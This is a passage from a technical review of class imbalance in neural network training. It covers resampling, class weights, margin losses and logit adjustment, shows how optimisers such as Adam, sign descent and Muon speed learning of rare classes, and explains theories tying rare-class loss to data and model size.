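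In the table above, rare classes lose images as common classes gain them, so either change could be responsible. To separate the two, Fang and colleagues kept five or six images in each rare class and enlarged only the common classes. Accuracy on the rare classes was lower when each common class had 1,000 times as many images as each rare class than when all classes were the same size. Adding common examples can therefore reduce accuracy on rare classes, at least when the rare classes are tiny.

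Feuer and Hegde (2023), in *Exploring Dataset-Scale Indicators of Data Quality*, reached a different conclusion from less extreme data. They trained a network on 100 classes of photographs from OpenImages, a naturally imbalanced collection, and tested it on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. They then changed the large and small classes separately:

| Training set | Images | Share in five largest classes | Classes with under 100 images | Accuracy |
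|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 135,000 | 64% | 9 | 67.7% |
| Large classes cut | 53,000 | 18% | 9 | 58.2% |
| Small classes enlarged | 190,000 | 45% | 0 | 82.2% |
| Balanced mixture | 130,000 | 5% | 0 | 82.5% |

Shrinking the large classes made the dataset more balanced but lowered accuracy. Enlarging the small classes raised accuracy almost to the level of a balanced set, although the five largest classes still held 45% of the images. Feuer and Hegde also found that balancing the 91 classes with more than 100 images produced only 39% of the possible gain. Most of the loss came from the nine smallest classes, and they recommend that anyone with limited resources enlarge those first.

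The roughly 55,000 added images came from ImageNet, the source of the test set, so some of the gain may come from training on images more like the test images. The accuracy figures also average over all classes, so they do not show whether cutting the large classes helped the rare ones. Even so, the results suggest that a shortage of rare examples does more damage than a surplus of common ones. This supports collecting new rare examples more than it supports oversampling, which only repeats the old ones.

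### Oversampling and undersampling

Fang and colleagues write oversampling as a change to the loss. If each rare example appears w times, the training objective becomes

(total loss on common examples + w × total loss on rare examples) / (n_A K_A + w n_B K_B)

where K_A common classes have n_A examples each and K_B rare classes have n_B each. They proved that the layer-peeled model then has the same solution as if each rare class had w × n_B examples. Setting w equal to the imbalance ratio restores the symmetric arrangement and removes minority collapse.

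They tested this on FashionMNIST with six images per rare class and 1,000 times as many per common class. Across two networks and three splits between common and rare classes, accuracy on rare classes rose by between 2.6 and 36.9 percentage points, with the largest rise from 20.3% to 57.2%. Judging by the published averages, accuracy on common classes changed by less than half a percentage point in all six comparisons.

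These figures are somewhat optimistic because w was chosen from four values (1, 10, 100 and 1,000) by performance on the test images. The value that made the classes equal, 1,000, was never the best. With it, the network trains on each of the six images 1,000 times for every pass through the common classes, which prevents the collapse in the last layer but encourages memorisation.

Undersampling instead discards examples from common classes. With a cap of m examples per class, class k keeps the smaller of n_k and m. In the 1,000-class example, cutting every class to the size of the rarest leaves 13,000 of the 100,000 images and removes 99.9% of the largest class. A cap of 100 keeps about 40,000. Undersampling reduces training compute, but it discards information about common classes without adding any about rare ones.

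Buda, Maki and Mazurowski compared the two methods in *A Systematic Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), which was the main reference on the subject for several years. They built imbalanced versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some with two class sizes and some with class sizes that decreased linearly. They varied the imbalance ratio and, in the two-size versions, the number of rare classes. Besides oversampling and undersampling, they tested two-phase training (first on balanced data, then on the original data) and a correction that divides each output probability by the frequency of its class.

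The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well the scores for a class rank its true members above other examples. Oversampling performed best in almost every setting. It worked best when it fully balanced the classes, and it didn't cause the overfitting seen with some older methods. The best amount of undersampling depended on how severe the imbalance was.

Feuer and Hegde cite this study as showing that oversampling is ineffective on neural networks, but it found the opposite. The study's advice to equalise the classes fully does conflict with the results of Fang and colleagues. This may be because the two studies used different measures, since a network can rank examples well and still put the boundary between classes in the wrong place. Neither study used a Zipf distribution, where fully equalising the classes would require repeating examples from some rare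 classes far more than others.

### Class weights

The simplest weight for loss reweighting is 1/π_k. In the 1,000-class example, this weights the last class 1,000 times as heavily as the first, while 1/√π_k weights it about 32 times as heavily.

In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical argument for weighting by 1/π_k. They minimise the class-balanced average of the training loss, which is equivalent to this weighting. They prove that when all feature and weight vectors are fixed at length one, the vectors that minimise this loss have the same symmetric arrangement as on balanced data, whatever the class sizes, so no rare classes collapse. The proof concerns the best fit to the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee good accuracy on new ones.

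Full inverse weighting may be too strong if the thousandth image of a class adds less information than the tenth. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, proposed a weight that allows for this. They imagine that a class contains M distinct items, and that each new example may duplicate one already in the dataset. The expected number of distinct items among n examples is then

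E_n = (1 − β^n) / (1 − β), with β = (M − 1)/M

The loss on each example gets a weight of 1/E_n. With β = 0, all weights are equal. As β approaches 1, E_n approaches n, and the method becomes ordinary inverse weighting. With β = 0.999, the largest class in the example has an effective size of about 1,000 instead of 13,360, while the smallest still has about 13, so the smallest class's weight is about 77 times the largest's. In practice M is unknown, so experimenters choose β by trial and error.

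### Class-dependent margins

The margin loss of Cao and colleagues, known as LDAM, requires the network to classify rare examples correctly with room to spare. It subtracts a margin Δ_y from the score of the correct class y before computing the loss:

loss = −log [ exp(z_y − Δ_y) / (exp(z_y − Δ_y) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j)) ], with Δ_y = c / n_y^(1/4)

The constant c scales all the margins. To keep the loss low, the network has to raise the correct class's score by an extra Δ_y, which is larger for rare classes.

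The fourth root comes from a bound on test error. For a class with n examples and margin Δ, the bound is roughly proportional to 1/(Δ√n). Moving the boundary between two classes enlarges one margin and shrinks the other by the same amount. Under this constraint, minimising the sum of the two bounds gives margins proportional to n^(−1/4). In the 1,000-class example, the margin of the rarest class is about 5.6 times that of the most common. This is a much gentler correction than weighting by 1/π_k. At test time the network uses its scores without any margin.

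### Logit adjustment and balanced softmax

Logit adjustment corrects for class frequency after training. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues developed it for long-tailed data in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020). It follows from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of class k given an input x is

p(k | x) = π_k p(x | k) / p(x)

Here p(x | k) is the probability of seeing x among examples of class k. Suppose that all classes were equally common but looked the same as before. Then π_k would become 1/K and p(x | k) would stay as it was, so the new probability of class k would be proportional to p(k | x)/π_k. Because the network's score z_k equals log p(k | x) plus a constant shared by all classes, dividing by π_k means subtracting its logarithm:

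adjusted score = z_k − τ log π_k

Bayes' rule gives τ = 1, but experimenters often tune τ because real networks' probabilities are inexact. Buda and colleagues tested the correction with τ = 1 when they divided output probabilities by class frequencies.

In the 1,000-class example, the adjustment raises the score of the last class relative to the first by log 1,000, or about 6.9. Suppose the network gives an image a 90% probability of being in the first class and 1% of being in the last. After adjustment, the last class is about 11 times as likely as the first. If the network's probabilities are right, the last class is the better choice on a test set with equal class sizes, but a poor one at natural frequencies, where about 90 of every 100 such images belong to the first class and one to the last.

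The method needs no retraining and leaves the network's features unchanged. But it relies on the network to distinguish a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.1%, which is difficult for a class with 13 training examples. It also cannot repair minority collapse, because if two equally rare classes have identical scores, adding the same amount to both leaves them tied.

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) moved the same correction into training in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*. Their balanced softmax computes the training probabilities as

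p_k = π_k exp(z_k) / (π_1 exp(z_1) + … + π_K exp(z_K))

and uses the plain scores z_k at test time. The factor π_k accounts for frequency, so the scores only need to represent how well the input fits each class. When all the scores are zero, the training probabilities already equal the class frequencies. The biases then have no initial gradient, and the network can skip the stage in which it lowers the scores of rare classes.

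For an example of class y, this loss can also be written as

log [1 + Σ_{j≠y} (π_j / π_y) exp(z_j − z_y)]

The correction therefore penalizes confusing a rare class with a common one especially heavily. It depends on both classes, whereas LDAM's margin depends only on the correct class. Li and colleagues use the name "logit adjustment" for a different method, which divides scores by class-dependent numbers, so their comments on it do not apply to the formulas above.

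### The cost to common classes

Most of these methods move the boundary between common and rare classes, so some common examples end up on the wrong side. Cao and colleagues measured the cost in 2019 on their imbalanced film reviews. The last column of the table recalculates their errors for a test set with the training set's 10:1 ratio:

| Training method | Error, positive (common) | Error, negative (rare) | Average of the two | Error at 10:1 |
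|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9% | 70.8% | 36.8% | 9.0% |
| Balanced sampling | 7.1% | 45.9% | 26.5% | 10.6% |
| Weights of 1/π_k | 5.2% | 42.1% | 23.7% | 8.6% |
| LDAM with late reweighting | 4.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 7.3% |

All three corrections made the network worse on common reviews and much better on rare ones. Balanced sampling raised the frequency-weighted error, but the other two lowered it, so correcting for rare classes does not always reduce accuracy at natural frequencies. The error could fall because ordinary training had not found the classifier with the lowest frequency-weighted error.

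The trade-off is stricter for logit adjustment. If a network's probabilities are exact, choosing the class with the highest unadjusted probability gives the highest possible accuracy at natural class frequencies. Adjustment can then only maintain or lower that accuracy, and any losses fall on the common classes. A shift of 6.9 changes few predictions where inputs clearly belong to one class, but it can reassign many common examples where common and rare classes look alike.

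## The view that the optimiser is at fault

Every correction described so far changes the training objective or the final scores, so doing better on rare classes often means doing worse on common ones. Kunstner and colleagues instead argue that rare classes lag because plain gradient descent takes tiny steps on the parameters those classes depend on. If so, a better update rule could lower the loss on rare classes sooner, with the same data and objective.

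### SGD, sign descent, Adam and Muon

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. SGD changes each parameter by −ηg, where g is that parameter's gradient and η is the step size. A parameter whose gradient is 1,000 times smaller therefore moves 1,000 times less. Many versions add momentum, which replaces g with a running total of recent gradients in which older ones count for less.

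Sign descent lowers a parameter by η if the gradient is positive and raises it by η if the gradient is negative, regardless of the gradient's size.

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It then changes the parameter by −ηm/√v. If the gradient is the same at every step, m/√v is either 1 or −1, so Adam moves exactly as sign descent does. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is small compared with √v, so Adam's steps are small. Theorists often study sign descent as a simpler stand-in for Adam.

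Muon, which dates from 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any gradient matrix G is a sum of simple patterns:

G = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Here the u vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the v vectors. The singular values σ_i measure the strength of each pattern. Muon sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so a weak pattern changes the matrix as much as a strong one. In practice, Muon applies a fast approximation of this step to a running total of gradients.

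### A quadratic example

Kunstner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has one parameter w_k for each class. The loss on class k is ½w_k², so the best value of every parameter is zero, and all of them start at 1. The average loss weights each class by its frequency:

L = ½(π_1 w_1² + π_2 w_2² + … + π_K w_K²)

The gradient for w_k is π_k w_k. Each step of gradient descent therefore multiplies w_k by 1 − ηπ_k.

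A step size of 1/π_1 brings the most common class to zero in one step. Any larger step makes w_1 overshoot, and a step above 2/π_1 makes it diverge, so there is little room to speed up the rare classes. With s = 1, π_k/π_1 equals 1/k, and after t steps

w_k = (1 − 1/k)^t

After 100 steps, w_k is about 0.37 at rank 100 and 0.90 at rank 1,000. Because the loss depends on the square of w_k, about 13% of the initial loss remains at rank 100 and 82% at rank 1,000.

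Sign descent with a step size of 0.01 brings every parameter from 1 to 0 in 100 steps, whatever the rank. Near the end of training, however, a constant step size usually makes a parameter jump back and forth across its best value.

Slow progress on rare classes matters to the average loss only if those classes together make up much of the data. With two classes split 99:1, 0.13% of the initial average loss remains after 100 steps of gradient descent. With a Zipf distribution (s = 1), 16% remains for 1,000 classes and 43% for 50,000.

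### Rare tokens in GPT-2

In their main experiment, Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The vocabulary had 50,608 tokens. They chose a constant step size for each optimiser by grid search, then tracked the training loss on the ten frequency groups described earlier.

SGD lowered the loss on common tokens but made little or no progress on rare ones, while Adam made progress on all ten frequency groups. After 15,000 steps of SGD, the loss on the rarest tenth of the text was still higher than before training. Under an exact Zipf distribution, that tenth would cover about 34,000 of the 50,608 distinct tokens. This increase fits the early stage of training, when a network learns the class frequencies and the loss on rare classes rises. SGD had not yet recovered from that rise on the rarest tokens.

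The loss on held-out text also differed between common and rare tokens, and Adam again did better on the rare ones, so its lead in this experiment was not just faster memorisation. The same pattern did not appear on held-out data in every one of the paper's other experiments, some of which used very small datasets, so the results below concern training loss.

### Image models with balanced controls

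Language models differ from image models in much more than class frequencies. To isolate the effect of imbalance, Kunstner and colleagues trained image networks on the barcoded MNIST and Heavy-Tailed ImageNet datasets described earlier, and compared them with balanced versions:

| Network | Balanced data | Heavy-tailed data |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (MNIST) | Both optimisers reach almost zero loss | Gradient descent stalls on the rare half of the data; Adam improves on both halves |
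| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | SGD and Adam perform similarly | SGD is slower, especially on rare classes |
| ResNet-18 with layer normalisation | Adam is slightly ahead | Adam's lead grows |
| Vision transformer (ImageNet) | SGD and Adam perform similarly | SGD gets worse; Adam hardly changes |

On the full ImageNet dataset, which is nearly balanced, SGD trained the vision transformer about as well as Adam did. The vision transformer shares its basic design with language models, so that design alone does not explain why SGD struggles with language. The result for layer normalisation, a method of rescaling the values inside a network, suggests that design still has some effect. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

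### Sampling noise, step length and class weights

Kunstner and colleagues found the same gap with full-batch gradient descent in a linear model, the small convolutional network and a one-layer transformer. Full-batch gradient descent includes every example in every step, so the gap can arise without the sampling noise caused by a rare class appearing in few random batches. Noise may still change the size of the gap, but they did not try to measure that effect.

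They also tested which part of Adam's update helps. Normalised gradient descent divides the whole gradient by its length, which changes the size of the step but not its direction. It helped, as did momentum, but neither helped rare classes as much as sign descent, which performed about as well as Adam. The main benefit therefore comes from rescaling parameters relative to each other. In one of these tests, only the last layer of a small transformer was trainable, so the gap does not depend on how the earlier layers learn.

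If class frequency causes the slow progress, giving rare classes more weight should help SGD. The researchers tried this on a small transformer, the linear model, the convolutional network and ResNet-18. With weights of 1/√π_k, SGD consistently reached a lower unweighted training loss than plain SGD, although the loss sometimes spiked on the convolutional network. Weights of 1/π_k did even better on the linear model and the convolutional network but worse on the transformer and ResNet-18.

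The quadratic example shows why the milder weights can be so effective. Weights of 1/√π_k replace each frequency with its square root. With the step size adjusted to match, w_k at rank 1,000 is 0.04 after 100 steps instead of 0.90.

Adding class weights to Adam brought no improvement over Adam alone, which suggests that the two changes address the same difficulty. Reweighting can lower the unweighted average loss by speeding up a slow optimiser, so this improvement does not show that the original objective was wrong.

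### Why gradients and curvature follow class frequency

The best step for a parameter depends on its curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameter moves, so a small gradient alone does not justify a larger step. For a quadratic loss with a single parameter, the ideal step is the gradient divided by the curvature. In the quadratic example, both the gradient and the curvature for w_k are proportional to π_k, so this division removes the effect of frequency. Gradient descent instead uses one step size for all parameters, and the parameters with the highest curvature limit how large it can be.

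Kunstner and colleagues found a similar relationship in linear softmax classifiers, where w_k is now the weight vector of class k. Suppose an example has input x and the model gives class k a probability of p_k. The example contributes:

- (p_k − 1)x to the gradient for w_k if it belongs to class k, and p_k x if it does not
- p_k(1 − p_k)xxᵀ to the curvature for w_k, whatever its class

At the start of training, p_k is 1/K for every class. The curvature is then the same for common and rare classes. As the model learns, it gives class k a substantial probability p on that class's own examples and only about 1/K on the others. Most of the gradient and curvature for w_k then comes from the examples of class k, which are a share π_k of the data:

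- size of gradient ≈ (1 − p)π_k × (length of the class's average input)
- size of curvature ≈ p(1 − p)π_k × (average squared length of the class's inputs)

If p and the inputs' lengths are similar across classes, gradient size and curvature both follow class frequency, so gradient size is a rough guide to curvature. Adam divides its steps by a running measure of gradient size, so it takes relatively larger steps where the curvature is low.

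This pattern emerges only once the model assigns examples to their correct classes, and it reverses at some parameter values, so it is not a general property of the loss. Under gradient descent, it appeared only for common classes because the model made so little progress on the rare ones.

The formal result also requires π_k to be much larger than 1/K. With s = 1, the share of the data in classes that meet this condition approaches 100% as K goes to infinity, but slowly. The proof sets the cut-off at the K/(log K)² most common classes, which hold about 58% of the data when K is 50,000. The mathematical explanation is therefore weakest for the rarest tokens.

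### How fast each class's loss falls

Kunstner and colleagues also proved a result about the speed of learning in a very simple case. All examples of a class are identical, and each class has its own input feature, so inputs from different classes are perpendicular. The classifier is linear, has no bias terms and starts with all weights at zero. Training uses infinitely small steps, a version of gradient descent known as gradient flow. After training for a time t, the loss on class k is:

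- of order 1/(π_k t) for gradient flow, once t is large enough
- exponentially small in t for sign descent, at a rate that does not depend on π_k

Under gradient flow, a class that is 1,000 times rarer takes about 1,000 times as long to reach the same low loss. Even common classes improve slowly towards the end of training, because their gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident. Sign descent avoids this slowdown because its step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient.

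The assumptions favour sign descent because each class has its own input feature. They also rule out large steps, although a single very large step of gradient descent would solve this problem. Without bias terms, the loss on rare classes lacks the initial rise seen in real networks.

The model learns rare classes as fast as common ones if all examples, including those of the same class, are perpendicular to each other, as the zero-centred random inputs described earlier nearly are. Training on one example then doesn't change the scores of any other. Every example has the same weight in the average loss, so the model learns each one at the same speed, however common its class is. Class frequency affects learning speed only when examples of the same class resemble each other, so that their gradients add up.

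Kunstner and colleagues consider overlapping inputs more realistic because a transformer's internal representations of tokens tend to point in similar directions, especially in deeper layers. They also stress that the delay is temporary. In a small linear problem, gradient descent eventually fitted every class, but the loss on the rarest ones took more than 1,000 steps to fall below its starting value.

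Accurate gradient sizes also help in the same linear set-up. In *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance*, Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025) added privacy-protecting noise to the gradients. Correcting Adam for the noise lowered its final training loss on the rarest classes from 5.1 to 4.8, compared with 6.7 for gradient descent and 4.9 for gradient descent with momentum.

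### How the delay grows with vocabulary size

Kunstner and Bach calculated how the number of training steps needed depends on the Zipf exponent and vocabulary size. They studied a bigram model, which predicts the next word from the current word alone. It stores a number for each pair of words and is trained to minimise squared error. They assumed that word frequencies follow Zipf's law with the same exponent s, both overall and among the words that follow any given word.

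With a step size of 1/π_1, the share of the excess error (the error above the lowest possible value) that remains after t steps of gradient descent is

π_1(1 − 1)^(2t) + π_2(1 − 2^(−s))^(2t) + … + π_K(1 − K^(−s))^(2t)

This is the same sum as in the quadratic example. For a large vocabulary of K words, the number of steps needed to reduce the excess error to a small share ε of its initial value grows as follows:

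- s < 1: K^s log(1/ε)
- s = 1: K^(1−ε)
- s > 1: (1/ε)^(s/(s−1)), which does not depend on K

The classic Zipf distribution, with exponent s = 1, is the worst case for gradient descent. When s is larger, a few common words make up most of the data, so a model can fit the rest poorly and still have a low average loss. When s is smaller, the rare words are more frequent, and gradient descent learns them sooner. At s = 1, word frequencies differ widely, but rare words still make up much of the data.

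For sign descent at s = 1, the number of steps grows only as √(K/ε). It must use a step size suited to the planned length of training, because it never settles with a constant one. The table applies the equations of Kunstner and Bach to two vocabulary sizes, and gives the approximate number of steps needed to remove 90% of the excess error:

| Exponent s | Gradient descent, 1,000 words | Sign descent, 1,000 words | Gradient descent, 50,000 words | Sign descent, 50,000 words |
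|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 140 | 55 |
| 1 | 190 | 36 | 5,500 | 250 |
| 2 | 14 | 45 | 14 | 320 |

At s = 1, increasing the vocabulary from 1,000 to 50,000 words raises sign descent's advantage from about 5 times to 22 times. At s = 2, gradient descent is faster. Sign descent's advantage therefore depends on how heavy the tail is.

The predictions were close to the results of training a bigram model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. But in this model, gradient descent is slow to learn the parts for rare current words. These words are inputs, so the model does not show that gradient descent is slow to learn rare output classes. It also uses squared error instead of cross-entropy.

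### A proof for the softmax loss

Yadav, Xie and Li, in *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025, revised 2026), addressed both limitations. They simplified a one-layer transformer in stages, first freezing everything except the output layer, then removing the attention layer, and finally giving every input token the same representation. Sign descent kept its advantage over SGD at each stage.

The final model ignores its input and has one score per token, so it only has to learn the token frequencies. The gradient for token k's score is p_k − π_k, the predicted frequency minus the true frequency. When both frequencies are tiny, gradient descent hardly changes the score, even if one is several times the other.

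In the 1,000-class example with s = 1, the rarest class starts with a predicted probability of 0.001 and has a true frequency of about 0.00013. The gradient for its score is the difference, 0.00087. With a step size of 2, the first step lowers the score by only 0.0017, although the logarithm of the class's probability has to fall by about 2.

Yadav and colleagues proved that gradient descent needs a number of steps almost proportional to the vocabulary size to reach a small fixed error, unless the step size grows with the vocabulary. Very large steps do not solve the problem, because they make training unstable near the best solution. After T steps of sign descent with a suitable step size, by contrast, the excess loss is at most

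(log K)² log T / (4T)

With 50,000 tokens and s = 1, the excess loss starts at about 3.26 nats. After 10,000 steps of sign descent, this formula guarantees that it is below 0.03 nats. For gradient descent, the corresponding bound, K/(4T), guarantees only that it is at most 1.25 nats.

These results assume exact gradients, and small batches can reverse sign descent's advantage. In a test with 10,000 tokens, sign descent ended with a higher loss than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024, but a lower loss at 32,768. The rarest token had a frequency of about 0.001%, so more than 99.9% of batches of 64 didn't contain it. Sign descent lowers the token's score by a full step when the token is absent from a batch and raises it by the same amount when the token appears. SGD raises the score by much more when the token appears than it lowers it when the token is absent, so the changes can balance when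 the predicted probability matches the token's true frequency.

The proof does not cover Adam, whose running averages keep some information about the size of gradients. Yadav and colleagues showed that existing theory gives Adam no better guarantee than gradient descent on this model, although Adam performed much better in their experiments. Adam's practical advantage on rare classes therefore still lacks a proof, and some later experiments did not reproduce the link between this advantage and class imbalance.

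### Muon and rare facts

Switching from Adam to another optimiser can help even where Adam already beats SGD. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model to answer questions about six facts for each of a set of fictional people, such as birthplace, university and employer.

The number of training examples per person followed a distribution close to Zipf's law with s = 1. One person had 196,608 question-and-answer pairs, while each of the 16,384 rarest people had six. The table gives the percentage of answers whose first token was correct:

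| Training steps | Pairs per person | Muon | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 96 | 99.6% | 93.6% | 31.4% |
| 5,000 | 24 | 96.4% | 29.8% | 14.8% |
| 5,000 | 6 | 32.0% | 11.0% | 8.4% |
| 10,000 | 96 | 100% | 100% | 42.2% |
| 10,000 | 24 | 100% | 89.0% | 29.4% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 97.6% | 26.4% | 12.6% |

All three optimisers did well on the most common people. As the number of examples per person decreased, SGD fell behind first, then Adam. Adam was still improving between 5,000 and 10,000 steps, so the final gap of 71 percentage points on the rarest people may reflect slower learning rather than a permanent limit.

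Wang and colleagues explain Muon's advantage by treating a weight matrix as a store of facts. Each fact adds a pattern that links an input, such as a person and a question, to an answer. Common facts produce stronger patterns in the gradient than rare facts do. Muon gives these patterns nearly equal strength, so the network learns rare facts almost as fast as common ones.

To test this, they used Muon for only some of the matrices and Adam for the rest. Earlier research had found that transformers store facts mainly in the feed-forward layers and in the attention layers' value and output matrices. Using Muon for just those matrices gave 95.4% accuracy on the rarest people after 10,000 steps. Using it only for the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights, gave 28.6%, close to Adam's result. Muon's standard implementation uses Adam for the output layer, so Muon's extra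 benefit comes mostly from the hidden layers, whereas the theories above mainly concern the output layer.

Suppose a simplified model with a single matrix and perpendicular inputs stores 999 facts, and the most common 20% of them make up 80% of the data. Under Wang and colleagues' formulas, a single step of gradient descent large enough to give the common facts a 90% probability leaves the rare facts at about 0.2%, while Muon brings both groups to about 90%.

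In this model, sign descent's result depends on how the facts are represented, while Muon's does not. Sign descent learns the facts equally well if each has its own input and output features. If facts share features, some can end up far behind others, even though the vectors that represent them are still perpendicular. This confirms that the separate features in Kunstner and colleagues' theorem favour sign descent.

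The experiment with fictional people measures recall of facts from the training set, not performance on new examples. Its rare items are people named in the questions, while the answers come from fixed lists that many people share. On ordinary web text, Muon reached a lower validation loss than Adam after 10,000 steps (3.57 versus 3.92 nats), but this loss is averaged over all tokens, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from rare ones.

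## The view that rare-class loss follows from example counts and model size

Some researchers argue that most of the loss on rare classes arises because a network cannot learn a class that has no training examples or store more than it can hold. A better optimiser can help the network learn rare classes sooner, but it cannot remove either limit. These researchers say that networks learn common classes first and rare ones later, and that more data and larger models make it possible to learn rarer classes. They therefore see high loss on the rarest classes as the normal result of limited data and model size.

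### Learning each class from its first example

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived this pattern from a learner that only memorises. It answers correctly for every class that has appeared at least once in training and fails on all the others. The expected error is therefore the chance that a class is missing from n training examples, (1 − π_k)^n, weighted by class frequency:

E(n) = Σ_k π_k (1 − π_k)^n

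Suppose the class frequencies follow Zipf's law with s above 1, which allows infinitely many classes. The factor (1 − π_k)^n is close to 0 for classes with many expected examples and close to 1 for classes with far fewer than one. The boundary lies near the rank at which the expected number of examples, nπ_k, equals 1. The error then follows in three steps:

- Because π_k is proportional to k^(−s), the boundary rank is proportional to n^(1/s).
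- The classes beyond rank k together hold a share of the data proportional to k^(−(s−1)).
- The error is roughly the share of data beyond the boundary, so it is proportional to n^(−(s−1)/s).

At s = 2, the exponent is 1/2 and the error is about 0.69/√n. After 10,000 examples, the boundary is near rank 78 and the error is about 0.7%. With a million examples, the boundary moves to rank 780 and the error falls to 0.07%. Halving the error takes four times as much data at s = 2, eight times as much at s = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as much at s = 1.1.

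A real network usually needs more than one example of a class to learn it. Zou and colleagues proved that the exponent stays the same if every class needs some fixed number of examples. At s = 2, needing ten examples instead of one makes the error about 3.5 times as large, but the error still falls at the same rate.

The power law breaks down at s = 1, because the frequencies of infinitely many classes could not add up to one. With a finite number of classes, Hutter's sum still works. The table compares the error at s = 2 with the 1,000-class example at s = 1:

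| Training examples | Error, s = 2, unlimited classes | Error, s = 1, 1,000 classes | Classes still unseen, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 50% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 21% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | almost 0 | almost none |

The s = 1 column has no fixed exponent. At first, each tenfold increase in data lowers the error by about 30 percentage points. The decline becomes exponential after about 7,500 examples, when even the rarest class has probably appeared. With 50,000 classes, each tenfold increase initially lowers the error by only about 20 points, and the exponential decline starts at around 570,000 examples.

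The last column is also the class-balanced error of this learner. After 1,000 examples it is 67%, while the frequency-weighted error is 21%.

Hutter also applied the model to the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted the error reasonably well at moderate sample sizes. Beyond that the error fell faster, as expected with a finite vocabulary. The model's main weakness is its assumption that learning about one class never helps with another, whereas real networks generalise.

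### Sudden learning and smooth averages

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues extends this reasoning from classes to skills. It assumes that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a method, such as continuing a numbered list. The network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it acquires the most frequently used ones first.

If the frequencies of use follow Zipf's law with exponent s, a network with the first q quanta has an excess loss proportional to q^(−(s−1)). Two further assumptions link q to resources:

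- **Model size.** If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, q is proportional to model size, and the excess loss falls with exponent s − 1.
- **Data.** If every quantum needs the same number of examples, q is proportional to n^(1/s), and the excess loss falls with Hutter's exponent, (s − 1)/s.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on the parity task described earlier, in which 500 subtasks follow a Zipf distribution with s = 1.4. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped quickly. The drop came earlier for more common subtasks, so the loss averaged over all 500 followed a smooth curve close to a power law. Wider networks and networks trained on more data solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

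The measured exponents did not match the theory exactly. The theory predicted that learning time would be inversely proportional to a subtask's frequency, but a subtask 100 times rarer took only about 42 times as long to learn. As a result, the average loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45 over training, rather than the predicted 0.29. The results for model size were noisier, possibly because a network's random starting weights influenced which subtasks it learned.

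The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia family of models, Michaud and colleagues found that test loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, which would imply s = 1.083 for the quanta. They then tried to measure s directly by grouping 10,000 correctly predicted tokens by how similar their gradients were. From the group sizes, they estimated s at about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the parity task, where the true value was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1.

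For most individual tokens, Pythia's loss also fell gradually across several model sizes rather than dropping at one. The theory can explain this if predicting a token usually draws on several quanta. However, a process with no separate pieces would produce much the same pattern, and Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

### Loss by frequency and model size

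In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same order in the facts that language models learn. Their training data described individuals who appeared with frequencies that followed a power law. They divided the facts into four groups by frequency and measured the validation loss on each group for models of different sizes.

The smallest models reduced the loss only on the most common facts. As model size grew, the loss on each rarer group began to fall in turn, while the loss on the common groups levelled off. Measured by accuracy, a model of a given size failed on facts below a threshold frequency, even after sufficient training. Larger models had a lower threshold.

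The theory treats a model as a limited amount of memory divided among facts. Suppose that each extra bit used to store a fact cuts the loss on that fact by a constant factor. The first bits should go to the most common fact, because they reduce the average loss most there. Once that fact is stored fairly accurately, a bit used for the second most common fact reduces the average loss by as much, and so on down the ranking.

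When memory is divided among facts in the best way, every fact that gets any memory contributes about the same amount to the average loss. Since common facts count for more in that average, the model must store them more accurately. Facts beyond a certain rank get no memory. That rank is proportional to the total memory, so the excess loss falls as a power of total memory with exponent s − 1, as in the quantization model.

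In the first training steps, loss fell on all four groups together, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the model learning sentence structure. After that, the common facts improved before the rare ones.

When all individuals were equally common, the loss hardly changed until the model reached a critical size, then dropped sharply and levelled off, rather than following a power law. This supports the idea that a smooth curve comes from learning items of different frequencies at different model sizes. It also suggests that skew might make learning easier.

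### Why small models lose rare tasks

A standard formula for a language model's loss is

L = L_0 + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data and the other symbols are constants. Even with unlimited data, the term A/N^α remains. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, asked which parts of the data this remaining loss comes from.

The researchers began with a network that learns 32 regression tasks through one shared hidden layer. Each task depends on several input features of differing importance. They proved that the best network of width w keeps the w features with the highest utility, defined as the task's frequency times the feature's importance.

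For example, suppose one task is eight times as common as another, and the jth feature of each has importance 1/j². The utilities are then in these proportions:

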